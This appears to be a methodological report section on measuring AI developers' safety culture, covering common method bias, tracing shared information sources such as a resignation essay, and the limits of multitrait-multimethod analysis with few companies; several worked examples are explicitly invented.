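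Changing the response format is easy but reduces the inflation less than other remedies do. Podsakoff and colleagues report that correlations between employees' helpfulness and evaluations of their performance were 39% larger when both scales had the same number of points, but switching between kinds of scale, such as agreement and frequency, has given mixed results. In the proposed design, employees fill in the survey and outside raters score the interviews, so format is unlikely to explain much of the agreement between the two methods.

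Format and question order matter more within the survey. In one experiment, questions about unrelated subjects correlated at 0.04 when six places apart and at 0.09 when next to each other. Including questions worded in the opposite direction, such as "Leaders here launch before safety checks are finished", can help identify people who agree with everything. But these questions sometimes correlate with one another just because they are negative, so researchers should test them before relying on them.

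Anonymity reduces the pressure to give acceptable answers, but it can also make people less careful, because nobody will hold them to what they wrote. If only the survey is anonymous, the opposing biases described above become more likely.

### Correcting for it afterwards

The most common statistical check for method bias is Harman's single-factor test. If a single factor explains less than half of the variation across all the survey questions, researchers conclude that method bias is not a problem. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, in *The biasing effect of common method variance*, use algebra to show that confidence in this test is misplaced.

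Suppose a survey has nine questions, three on each of three facets, with Lance and colleagues' average variance shares and a true correlation of 0.3 between facets. Questions on the same facet then correlate at 0.58 and questions on different facets at 0.30. The first factor explains (1 + 2 × 0.58 + 6 × 0.30) / 9, or 44%, of the variation, so the survey passes even though the method accounts for 18% of the variation.

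The test can also raise a false alarm. With the shares from the original example and a true correlation of 0.5 between facets, the first factor explains 61% of the variance. A survey with no method variance would produce the same correlations if its questions were more accurate and the true correlation were 0.67, so no calculation based on those correlations alone could distinguish the two surveys.

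Podsakoff and colleagues advise against ever using Harman's test, and they criticise recent claims that method bias is harmless for relying heavily on such checks. Bozionelos and Simmering's *Methodological Threat or Myth?* (2022) is one of the works they criticise. A more elaborate method adds an unmeasured "method factor" to the statistical model, but in one simulation it correctly identified whether method variance was present only about 41% of the time.

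A better option is to measure a suspected bias directly and remove its influence. Schmitt and Stults describe a study by Schriesheim that did this with a scale for leniency, the tendency to rate people too favourably. Agreement on the same trait fell only slightly, and different traits became easier to distinguish. In another study, Holzbach removed the influence of supervisors' overall ratings of employees from their ratings of separate qualities. The average correlation between those qualities fell from 0.62 to 0.12.

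Such results are less reassuring than they look, because the overall rating may be partly correct. For AI developers, the equivalent would be asking employees how much they like their company and removing the influence of their answers from the correlations. Suppose there is no shared bias, but employees like a company partly because it is safe, and liking correlates at 0.5 with each facet. In the worked example, removing the influence of liking lowers the validity coefficient from 0.49 to 0.42 and the correlation between different facets from 0.245 to 0.14. Much as in Schriesheim's study, agreement falls slightly and the facets look more distinct, even though there was no bias to correct.

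Brannick, Chan and colleagues (2010) conclude in *What Is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?* that most remedies help somewhat, but none prevents faulty inferences. Their panel included Lance and Spector, who think the problem is exaggerated but share this caution about the remedies. Researchers who correct for liking should therefore also publish the uncorrected matrix and explain why they think employees' affection for a company is a bias rather than a response to how it treats safety.

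## Tracing common information sources in evidence about AI developers

An employee's survey answer can be honest and unaffected by fear or loyalty, yet add no new evidence because it comes from an article that the interviewees and the people scoring the company's conduct have also read. To detect this, researchers have to trace the information behind each score.

### How one resignation can reach three methods

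David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its preparedness framework (the company's policy on severe risks) and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied, as noted earlier, that it slows down when it needs to.

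Suppose researchers were studying OpenAI that month. The essay could reach all three of their methods:

- In the survey, an employee who never worked with Robinson reads the essay and gives a lower rating for how the company treats people who raise concerns.
- In an interview, someone asked about the last person to object on safety grounds describes Robinson's departure as the press reported it.
- For the conduct record, a coder sees the news and notes that a critic no longer works there.

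OpenAI would then get three low scores on raising concerns because of one man's account. The company's reply could instead raise its scores if employees and coders accepted its claim about slowing down without checking it.

The coder's entry would be doubtful anyway. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that Robinson resigned because he thought the culture was too risky. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he thought changing the culture from inside was nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. Neither reason involves a reprisal. A sensible rule would count a resignation against a developer only if documents show that the developer had already cut the person's pay, role or responsibilities.

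Two methods can pick up the same event and still provide separate evidence of it. If an employee sees managers exclude a critic from meetings, and a personnel file shows that the critic lost responsibilities, the researchers have two observations of one reprisal. They have only one observation if the employee and the person coding the company's conduct both know about the reprisal only from reading the critic's essay.

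The Indian Express, Mint, People Matters and Tom's Hardware all covered the resignation, but their accounts rest on the same essay by Robinson, and the first three also quote the same statement from OpenAI. The four articles therefore draw on only two informants, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how much independent evidence there is.

Robinson may also have influenced evidence that looks independent of him. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which placed OpenAI second of nine companies, uses developers' safety reports and frameworks as evidence. Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and helped draft its framework. His work may therefore be behind both his criticism of OpenAI and the company's relatively good grades. His essay also cites the Hugging Face breach, so a study that used the essay as testimony and the breach as evidence of conduct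 would count the breach twice.

### Why the matrix can miss a shared source

Researchers are less likely to notice a source that affects only one facet than an error that affects every facet equally, because only the error raises the correlations between different facets.

The earlier example had a validity coefficient of 0.49 for every facet and a correlation of 0.245 between different facets across methods. Suppose people take a resignation essay only as a sign of how a company treats critics, and the essay accounts for 20% of the variation in both the survey and the interview scores for raising concerns, replacing random error. The table compares this with a real improvement in how both methods measure the facet, which raises *t* (the weight of the facet in each score) from 0.7 to 0.83.

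| Correlation | Original | Shared essay | Better measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising concerns, survey with interview | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Raising concerns with another facet, survey with interview | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.29 |
| Gap between the two rows above | 0.245 | 0.445 | 0.40 |
| Raising concerns with another facet, both from the survey | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.54 |

The essay makes raising concerns look more distinct than better measurement would. The facet now passes Campbell and Fiske's third rule, because 0.69 exceeds 0.495. It also looks more reliable, since the consistent share of variation in each score rises from 74% to 94%.

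The only clue is that the correlation with other facets stays at 0.245 instead of rising to 0.29. With ten developers, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.3, so nobody could detect the difference.

In a sample of ten companies, one essay about one company could account for a fifth of the variation between companies if it moved that company's score by about 1.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of survey averages is 0.3 points (an invented figure), that is less than half a point on a five-point scale.

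A third method can reveal the problem if the essay hasn't influenced it. Suppose the conduct record measures raising concerns as accurately as the other two methods originally did. It would correlate with each of them at 0.49, while they would correlate with each other at 0.69. If the coders had used the essay too, all three correlations would be 0.69, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

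### Who supplied the existing evidence

Much of the published evidence about AI developers overlaps in this way.

| Evidence | Who supplied the information | Who was selected | What it shares with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute index | Companies, benchmark testers, journalists and outside researchers | Nine companies, graded by seven reviewers whom the institute chose | Evidence from SaferAI, and press reports of disputes |
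| SaferAI's ratings | Companies, through their published safety frameworks | Twelve companies with such a framework | Many of the documents behind the index |
| Press reports with unnamed staff | Current and former employees | People a reporter could reach who agreed to talk | Possibly the same people who answer surveys and interviews |
| Court and tribunal testimony | Employees and the employers they are in dispute with | People whose dispute reached a hearing | Press coverage and, through it, the index |
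| Headcounts of safety staff from public job profiles | Employees who describe their own jobs online | People with a current profile | Departures that also make the news |
| Movchan Agency's poll | People described as "AI workers" | Respondents to a marketing firm's survey | News coverage that other respondents may have read |

SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence it had used to assess those frameworks. The institute also adopted SaferAI's indicators, but its own reviewers decided the grades. If the two ratings agree about a company's framework, that mainly shows that two groups read similar documents in a similar way.

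Outside ratings of a company's safety culture do not always agree. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for "speak-up culture" because of promises in the company's framework. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI's whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10. It looked for 29 features, such as a deadline for acknowledging reports, and awarded no points where it had no information. The ratings differ over what xAI has written down or told the institute, not over how it treats employees who object.

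AIWI, the nonprofit that runs the anonymous staff questionnaire described earlier, also supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies. The respondents are different, so the staff answers could still be independent of the index. But a researcher who uses both should check whether AIWI's knowledge of the companies influenced what the institute's researchers looked for.

Press reports based on unnamed employees can reveal what companies keep quiet, but nobody outside the newsroom can tell who the sources are. Some of Mills's sources for his report on unreleased models could also answer a staff survey or give an interview, especially if they work in small safety teams. The report, survey and interview would then agree partly because they drew on the same people.

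Court testimony is easier to trace because the witness is usually named and the employer can respond. But it comes only from disputes that reached court, which may have little to do with AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on whether Google DeepMind staff can speak up includes the case of a Google UK sales employee who said managers retaliated after she reported a colleague's sexual misconduct. Google denied this, and a judge dismissed her claims. The case is weak evidence of how an AI researcher who wanted to delay a launch would be treated.

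The institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. There would be no record if employees had nothing to report, but also if they were afraid to speak.

A headcount of safety staff taken from public job profiles partly reflects a company's hiring decisions, but it also depends on how employees describe their work and when they update their profiles. A departure like Robinson's would lower the headcount by one. If it also made survey answers less favorable that month, the two measures would agree because of a single event.

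### Who answers for the companies

The Future of Life Institute emailed its company questionnaire on 20 April 2026 with a personalised link that the recipient could share with colleagues. Each company therefore decided who would answer, knowing that the institute planned to publish the responses. One response on retaliation includes the phrase "Notwithstanding the way this question is worded", which sounds more like an official statement than an engineer's description of their workplace.

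Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Google DeepMind does not publish its whistleblowing policy, which scored 5.6 out of 10 based on what the company told the institute. That is close to the scores of Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4), which both publish their policies. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions and scored zero. The scores therefore partly measure willingness to answer, and the institute says it cannot independently verify individual company claims.

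The institute also warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, though it tries to assess the culture directly with an indicator that covers past whistleblowing cases, leaks and safety-related departures. The Summer 2026 edition cannot include Robinson's resignation because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. A later edition could include it, and a researcher comparing that edition with a survey from autumn 2026 would have to check whether the essay had influenced both.

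### One panel and one evidence file

The index grades companies in six areas, including governance and information sharing. On its scale, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

| Company | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (3.0) | B+ (3.3) |
| OpenAI | C (2.0) | B− (2.7) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.7) | B− (2.7) |
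| Meta | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) |
| Z.ai | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.7) | D (1.0) |
| xAI | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | D− (0.7) |
| Mistral | F (0) | D− (0.7) |

The correlation is 8.36 / √(9.66 × 8.10), or about 0.95. Even with only nine companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.99. Companies with better governance grades clearly tend to have better information-sharing grades.

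The Future of Life Institute gave its seven reviewers the same evidence, had them grade the areas that matched their expertise, and averaged the grades. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the areas are different traits, and the panel with its shared evidence is one method. All 15 correlations among the six areas therefore come from a single method, so they are not validity coefficients and cannot show whether another method would agree.

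There are particular reasons to expect a high correlation between information sharing and governance. Whether a company answered the questionnaire is an indicator under information sharing, and the answers supply evidence for governance. The definitions also overlap, since the index's methodology introduces governance with the same sentence that the grading sheet uses for information sharing. This may be an editing mistake, and the indicators differ, but it makes the two areas harder for readers to tell apart.

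The correlation is still 0.91 among the five companies that answered the questionnaire, so the questionnaire seems to explain little of it. Governance has a lower correlation, 0.77, with current harms, an area that relies more on outside benchmarks. This is consistent with common documents raising the 0.95 correlation between governance and openness. But those two areas may also be more closely related in reality, and nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

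A second panel grading the same file would show how consistent the grading is, which is closer to reliability than to validity. Outsiders cannot calculate the consistency of the present panel's grades because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Giving another panel evidence from staff interviews alone would be a better test of validity, provided none of its members had already studied the index.

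### The poll of silent AI workers

Movchan Agency polled "AI workers", which seems to fill a gap in the index. In the poll, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern. Mousicos also reports that 54% had done so more than once, and that fear of an industry blacklist (42%) was a slightly more common reason than fear of losing equity.

A marketing firm benefits from a striking headline, which is a reason to examine the sample but doesn't make the result false. A researcher would need to know how many people answered, how Movchan found them and where they worked, since "AI workers" are a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers. The percentages also combine all the respondents, so they cannot be used to score any individual company.

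How the poll recruited respondents matters because 72% of them also said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. Worry about AI may be that common in the industry, or the poll may have attracted people who were already worried. If it attracted worried people, the 82% figure would overstate how common silence is even among the wider group.

The poll can still help researchers design a study. Unlike fear of losing shares, fear of being blacklisted could persist after people change employers, so a promise from their present company would not remove it. Researchers could ask about the two fears separately, but they should leave the 82% out of the matrix.

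### A source log

A source log records how the information behind each score reached the person who gave it. After each example, interviewers can ask "How do you know about this?" and note whether the interviewee saw it, heard it from someone involved or read about it. Coders can list each document and where its information came from. The survey can ask the same question once per facet and record the date of each answer, so that researchers can compare answers from before and after a major news story.

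The log should also record why a coder looked for each piece of evidence. If an essay mentions a reprisal and the coder then finds it in a court file, the file is independent evidence, but the coder chose the case because of the essay. The coder might never have searched for a similar reprisal at a company without a famous critic.

Here is an invented log of five scores for raising concerns. Interview scores are averages on a five-point scale, and conduct scores are the share of known critics who kept their position.

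| Score | Information behind it | Shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, interview: 1.5 | Six of 12 interviewees described a case they had read about in a former colleague's essay. | Essay |
| Developer A, conduct: 50% | Three of six critics kept their position. The coder knew of one who did not only from news about the essay. | Essay |
| Developer B, interview: 4.5 | Six of 12 interviewees repeated examples from a company blog post. | Blog post |
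| Developer B, conduct: 90% | Nine of ten critics kept their position. Five of the nine appeared only in the blog post. | Blog post |
| Developer C, conduct: 60% | Three of five critics kept their position, according to court files that no interviewee mentioned. | None found |

Under the coding rules described earlier, the coder should not have used staff testimony. The log shows that the essay reached the coder through a news report. It also shows that a shared source can make a company look better, as the blog post did for developer B.

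### Removing the shared sources

The test is to remove everything that depends on a shared source, recalculate the correlation and report both values. The full scores for eight developers in the same invented study are as follows.

| Developer | Interview | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 50% |
| B | 4.5 | 90% |
| C | 2 | 60% |
| D | 2 | 80% |
| E | 3 | 70% |
| F | 3 | 50% |
| G | 4 | 90% |
| H | 4 | 70% |

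The correlation between the interview and conduct scores is 0.65. The simplest version of the test drops developers A and B, whose scores on both methods depend on a shared source, and the correlation among the remaining six is 0.32.

Removing extreme cases often lowers a correlation even when nothing is wrong with them, and A and B have the lowest and highest interview scores. Dropping B and G instead of A and B lowers the correlation further, to 0.24, although G has no shared source. The fall after dropping A and B therefore doesn't show that shared sources caused half of the agreement.

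A better version keeps both developers and removes only the affected information. Without the six interviewees who relied on the essay, A's interview score rises from 1.5 to 2. Without the critic whom the coder knew from the same essay, A's conduct score becomes three out of five, or 60%. B's interview score falls to 4, and its conduct score falls to four out of five, or 80%. The correlation across all eight developers is then 0.47.

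The researchers should report the 0.65 and the 0.47, and explain what they removed. They should include the 0.32 only with a warning about the extreme cases. With eight developers, all three figures are very uncertain, so the differences between them justify a closer look at the sources but don't measure bias.

Removing interviewees also makes the interview results less reliable. If a tenth of the variation lies between companies, as assumed earlier, cutting the number of interviews from 12 to six lowers the reliability from 0.57 to 0.40. Researchers can check how much this matters by removing six interviewees at random from both A and B, recalculating the correlation, and repeating this many times. If random removal lowers the correlation as much as removing the people who cited the essay or the blog post, the shared sources may not be responsible for the drop.

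The test shows how much agreement remains among people who did not get their information from the essay. The lower figure is not necessarily closer to the truth. The essay may describe the worst reprisal at developer A accurately, in which case removing it makes the company look better than it is. Researchers should decide which kinds of source to remove before they see the effect, since otherwise they could keep removing sources until they got the result they expected.

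Even a careful log will miss some shared sources, because people forget where they learned something, and an internal message that the whole company read may never come up in an interview. If a correlation remains after researchers remove the shared sources they found, it may still come from ones they missed.

The rest of the matrix needs recalculating too. If removing an essay lowers the validity coefficient for raising concerns from 0.69 to 0.49 but leaves that facet's correlations with other facets at 0.245, the essay probably affected that facet alone. If those correlations also fall, the essay may have influenced people's opinion of the whole company, or removing it may have discarded accurate information about several facets.

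## Analysing the matrix with few companies: a worked example

After tracing their sources, researchers still have to fill in the matrix and interpret its correlations. They may have only eight frontier developers to compare. This section uses an invented matrix to show how much they could learn from so few companies.

This example extends the earlier one, in which a survey and an interview shared some error. Both methods have the same weights as before (*t* = 0.7 for the facet and *m* = 0.5 for the method), and any two facets still have a true correlation of 0.5. The example adds a conduct record, which also has *m* = 0.5 but measures the facets a little less accurately (*t* = 0.6) and shares no error with the other methods. Facet A is safety before schedule, B is raising concerns and C is learning from incidents. Method 1 is the conduct record, 2 is the survey and 3 is the interview. As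 before, reliabilities are in brackets, validity coefficients are in bold and correlations within one method are in italics.

| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.61) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | *0.43* | (0.61) | | | | | | | |
| C1 | *0.43* | *0.43* | (0.61) | | | | | | |
| A2 | **0.42** | 0.21 | 0.21 | (0.74) | | | | | |
| B2 | 0.21 | **0.42** | 0.21 | *0.495* | (0.74) | | | | |
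| C2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | **0.42** | *0.495* | *0.495* | (0.74) | | | |
| A3 | **0.42** | 0.21 | 0.21 | **0.69** | 0.445 | 0.445 | (0.74) | | |
| B3 | 0.21 | **0.42** | 0.21 | 0.445 | **0.69** | 0.445 | *0.495* | (0.74) | |
| C3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | **0.42** | 0.445 | 0.445 | **0.69** | *0.495* | *0.495* | (0.74) |

Researchers could expect these correlations if they studied a very large number of such companies. Eight companies would give figures scattered widely around them.

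### Applying the four rules

Validity coefficients of 0.69 and 0.42 are large enough to be interesting, but the first rule requires them to differ significantly from zero, and whether they do depends on the number of companies. All nine coefficients pass the second rule, because 0.69 is higher than 0.445 and 0.42 is higher than 0.21.

The third rule compares the correlation between two methods measuring the same facet with the correlations between different facets within each method. The survey and interview pass because their correlation of 0.69 is higher than the 0.495 within each. The conduct record fails with both of the other methods because its correlation of 0.42 with each is lower than the 0.43 within the conduct record and the 0.495 within the survey or interview. The fourth rule cannot be tested here because every pair of facets is equally related.

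Random error does not explain the failures. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects for random error. This raises 0.42 to 0.63, which is still below the other two correlations, because they rise from 0.43 to 0.70 and from 0.495 to 0.67.

The failures do not make the conduct record the worst method. Its coefficients are lower partly because it is slightly less accurate, but also because no shared error inflates them. It also gives better evidence of how distinct the facets are. When conduct is paired with either other method, dividing the correlation between different facets by the validity coefficient gives 0.21 / 0.42, or 0.50, which is the true correlation between facets. Pairing the survey with the interview gives 0.445 / 0.69, or 0.64, which makes the facets look more alike than they are. With real data, this calculation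 depends on the assumption that the conduct record shares no error with the other methods.

Schmitt and Stults describe a widely used summary, based on analysis of variance, that averages each type of correlation over the whole matrix. Those averages would hide the problem here. The validity coefficients average 0.51 and the correlations within methods average 0.47, so the matrix seems to pass the third rule even though six of its nine validity coefficients fail it.

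### How uncertain the correlations are

The usual way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* is to convert it with a formula from the statistician R. A. Fisher:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With *n* cases, the standard error of z is about 1 / √(*n* − 3). For a correlation of 0.42 and eight companies, z is 0.448 and its standard error is 0.447. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.43 to 1.32, which converts back to correlations of −0.40 to 0.87. For a correlation of 0.69, the interval is −0.03 to 0.94. Both intervals include zero, so neither correlation is significantly different from zero and the whole matrix fails the first rule. The method also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, and eight companies are too few to check this.

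If the true correlation is 0.42, a sample of eight companies has about a 16% chance of producing a negative correlation. The matrix has six such correlations, so on average about one would be negative even though all three methods work.

The correlation of 0.69, which shared error has inflated, becomes significant with nine companies, but the correlation of 0.42, which is free of that error, needs 23. The Future of Life Institute's index covered nine companies and SaferAI's ratings covered 12. With either number of companies, only the inflated correlation would be significant.

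### Comparing teams instead of companies

Researchers could treat each of a company's many teams as a case. With 40 independent teams, the interval for 0.42 narrows to about 0.12 to 0.65.

However, teams in one company are not independent. They have the same chief executive, policies and news coverage, so a fifth team from a developer adds less information than the first team from another. A rough correction is

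effective number = *n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₁*p*₂]

where *n* is the number of teams, *k* the number in each company, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the proportions of variation in the two scores that lie between companies. With five teams in each of eight companies and half of the variation in both scores between companies, the result is 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 20. The interval for 0.42 is then about −0.03 to 0.73, which again includes zero.

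This is an approximation, and with only eight companies the estimates of *p*₁ and *p*₂ will be poor. It does show that adding teams within each company helps only up to a limit. Ten teams per company would provide about as much information as 25 independent teams, and an unlimited number would provide only as much as 32.

Conduct is the hardest of the three methods to score by team. Incident logs may show which team was responsible and what it changed, and personnel records may show how a team treated someone who raised a concern. But executives often decide whether to postpone a launch, so that decision is weak evidence about any one team. Giving every team its company's conduct score would not help, because there would still be only eight different conduct scores. Team-level analysis therefore works better for raising concerns and learning from incidents than for putting safety before schedule,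 and it requires the kind of internal access that auditors might have.

### When individual answers can become a team score

A team average is meaningful only if the team's members broadly agree. One common measure of agreement is

r_wg = 1 − (variance of the answers / variance of random answers)

On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2 if every answer is equally likely. Suppose six members of a team answer 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The variance is 0.4 and the agreement is 0.80. Another team answers 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Both teams average 4, but the second team's variance is 2.4, so its agreement is below zero. If the two low answers came from the team's safety engineers, the average would hide an important difference between them and their colleagues.

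Researchers often require agreement of at least 0.70, but this threshold is a convention, and the agreement score depends on how random answers are assumed to be distributed. If employees are generally generous and choose only 3, 4 or 5, random answers among those three options have a variance of 0.67. The first team's agreement then falls from 0.80 to 0.40.

Teams must also differ from one another for their averages to be correlated. The intraclass correlation measures this difference as the proportion of variation in individual answers that lies between teams. If it is 0.20, a team needs about 12 answers for its average to have a reliability of 0.75, according to the formula used earlier for company averages. Forty teams would need 480 survey answers and, if interview answers vary in the same way, 480 interviews with different people. Few studies could include so many interviews, and many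 teams are too small to provide 12 people, so comparing survey scores with conduct is more practical for teams.

Leaving out teams whose members disagree is risky because disagreement may itself be a sign of a poor safety climate. It is better to report how many teams fell below the agreement threshold and calculate the matrix with and without them.

### Agreement within companies and between them

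Researchers can reduce the effect of a company's reputation by centring the scores, which means subtracting the company's average from each of its teams' scores. Here are invented scores for nine teams.

| Company | Survey scores of its three teams | Conduct scores of the same teams |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 60%, 70%, 80% |
| E | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 50%, 60%, 70% |
| F | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 40%, 50%, 60% |

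Within each company, the teams with better survey scores also have better conduct, so the correlation between centred scores is +1. But company F has the best average survey score and the worst average conduct, and the correlation between company averages is −1. Correlating all nine teams without centring gives −0.32, which describes neither relationship.

This could happen if F's employees admire their company and rate every team generously. Their answers would still identify its weaker teams, but would be misleading about how F compares with its rivals. Strong agreement among centred team scores could therefore justify using the survey to find weaker teams within a company, but not to compare companies, as a regulator would need to do.

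Centring removes any bias that affects all teams in a company equally, along with any real difference between companies. Biases that differ between teams, such as fear of one manager, remain. With 40 teams in eight companies, the interval for a centred correlation of 0.42 is about 0.09 to 0.67 if the teams' remaining errors are independent.

### The main factor models

Many researchers prefer factor models to comparing correlations by eye, because these models estimate how much of each score comes from the facet, the method and random error. The three main versions make different assumptions about methods.

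The **correlated traits and correlated methods** model, used earlier to show the effect of shared error, allows facets to correlate with one another and methods with one another, but not facets with methods. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, points out that the "method" factors are characteristics of the people being measured. In a study of companies, the survey's method factor would be something like how generously each company's staff answer questionnaires.

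This model generated the invented matrix, but fitting the model to that matrix could not reliably recover the original numbers. The two explanations in this table give exactly the same correlations.

| | Original explanation | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation between facets | 0.50 | 0 |
| Facet's share of survey and interview variation | 49% | 24.5% |
| Method's share of survey and interview variation | 25% | 49.5% |
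| Facet's share of conduct variation | 36% | 18% |
| Method's share of conduct variation | 25% | 43% |
| Correlation between survey and interview method effects | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of each with the conduct method effect | 0 | 0.46 |

Under the alternative explanation, method accounts for about twice as much of the survey's variation as the facet does. Both explanations imply the same correlations, so no number of companies could show which is right. Real matrices are less regular and so provide more information for fitting the model, but similar difficulties are common. Brannick and Spector, in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, fitted this kind of model to 18 published matrices and had estimation problems with all but one.

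The **correlated-errors model** has no method factors. Instead, it allows the errors of measures that use the same method to correlate. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, compared it with the correlated-methods model on 255 matrices from real data and 180 from simulations. The correlated-errors model gave proper solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones, compared with 24% and 22% for the correlated-methods model.

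This requires assuming that errors in different methods are unrelated, which is false for the survey and interview in the example. Under this assumption, the validity coefficients alone imply that the facet accounts for 0.69 × 0.42 / 0.42, or 69%, of the variation in survey scores and 0.42 × 0.42 / 0.69, or 26%, of the variation in conduct scores. The figures used to build the matrix were 49% and 36%. The bias shared by the survey and interview raises the estimate for the survey and lowers the one for conduct, even though the calculation gives a proper solution.

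Eid's *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* proposes a model with one fewer method factor than there are methods. The researcher chooses a reference method, and the model describes how far the others agree with it. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015) explains that this suits methods with fundamentally different perspectives, such as a self-report and a parent's report. Randomly chosen students rating a professor are interchangeable and call for a different model. Employees who answer the same survey are similar to those students, but a survey and a conduct record are fundamentally different, so Eid's model suits comparing them.

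Researchers usually choose as the reference the method they trust most or, if they have no good theory about which to trust, the one most unlike the others. For AI developers, conduct is a sensible reference. In the invented matrix, it shares 0.63², or about 39%, of the consistent variation in the survey. With the interview as reference, the figure would be 87%. The facet actually accounts for 66% of the survey's consistent variation, so neither figure measures the survey's accuracy. Researchers must therefore choose and justify the reference in advance, because choosing the interview over conduct would make the same survey look more than twice as good.

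The usual measures of model fit may not reveal a bad choice of model either. In simulations by Geiser and colleagues, they often failed to identify a wrong model.

### Why eight companies are too few

None of these models can be estimated in the ordinary way from eight companies. For each measure, the companies' differences from the average score add up to zero, so any seven of them determine the eighth. Each measure therefore contains only seven independent pieces of information about how the companies differ.

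With nine measures, this means that at least two can be calculated exactly from the others, even if the measures are unrelated. Such a covariance matrix is called singular. Deng, Yang and Marcoulides (2018), in *Structural Equation Modeling With Many Variables*, explain that the standard method, maximum likelihood, is then undefined. Its formula includes the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, but a singular matrix has a determinant of zero, and zero has no logarithm. Robertson and Symons (2007), in *Maximum likelihood factor analysis with rank-deficient sample covariance matrices*, worked out the exceptions for factor models in general, but researchers should not expect ordinary software to give a usable answer.

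Some programs avoid the problem by adding a constant to each variance. One recommendation in the review by Deng and colleagues is to add the number of measures divided by the number of cases. Here that is 9 / 8, or 1.125, which is more than the variance of a standardised score. The program may then produce estimates, but they would depend heavily on the added constant.

With ten companies, the matrix could be non-singular, but ten is still far too few to fit the correlated-methods model, which has 33 unknowns for a matrix of this size. Marsh and Bailey found that the model was usually ill-defined for small matrices and small samples, and their smallest sample was 125. Even a much simpler model needs more than ten companies. In *A Comparison of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Lüdtke, Ulitzsch and Robitzsch (2021) simulated two facets with three questions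 each. With 30 cases and a true correlation of 0.3, ordinary estimation gave a usable answer only 51% of the time.

### What researchers can do instead

| Approach | What it can answer | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team-level analysis | Do the methods identify the same strong and weak teams? | Many teams and conduct scores for each | Agreement may not hold between companies |
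| Repeated measurement | Do scores from different methods change together? | Several rounds with the same questions and rules | Companies change slowly, so rounds overlap |
| Bayesian estimates | How should the data change an earlier estimate? | A justified prior | The prior may decide the answer |
| Written case comparison | Do the methods tell the same story about a particular company, and why? | Detailed evidence on each company | Results do not generalise easily |

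Team-level analysis is the most promising option if companies provide access. *Multilevel CFA MTMM Model for Nested Structurally Different Methods* presents a version of the reference model for nested data, such as teams within companies. Even with that model, answering questions about companies would still require more than eight of them.

Repeated measurement needs less access. Measuring eight companies every year for four years gives 32 sets of scores, but these largely repeat each other if cultures are stable. If 80% of the variation in both scores lies between companies, the 32 sets are equivalent to only about 11 independent ones under the correction used for teams. Repeated measurement is more useful for making the scores reliable. Averaging four years of conduct scores would raise their reliability from 0.61 to 0.86, and the expected correlation with the survey from 0.42 to about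 0.50, provided the culture stays the same and the errors in each year are unrelated.

If the culture changes, researchers can test whether companies whose survey scores fall also behave worse. They should first subtract each company's average and each year's average, because otherwise an industry-wide scandal could lower every score in one year and make the methods appear to agree.

A Bayesian analysis can avoid the technical failures described above. It starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and then updates it using the data. According to *Bayesian Versus Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Multitrait–Multimethod Confirmatory Factor Models*, even priors that treat all possible values as equally likely produce admissible solutions for the correlated-methods model. But an admissible solution may still be wrong. In Lüdtke and colleagues' simulations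 with 30 cases, such priors made the estimated correlation more accurate overall when the true correlation was 0.3, but when it was 0.7, the estimates were too low by about 0.2 on average.

With eight companies, estimating one correlation at a time is more sensible. Lüdtke and colleagues describe each prior by a best guess and the number of cases that guess counts as, which makes the prior's influence easy to see. The table combines an observed correlation of 0.42 from eight companies with three guesses, each given the same weight as the data. The calculation is approximate and uses Fisher's z.

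| Prior guess | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | −0.38 to 0.69 |
| 0.27 | 0.35 | −0.25 to 0.75 |
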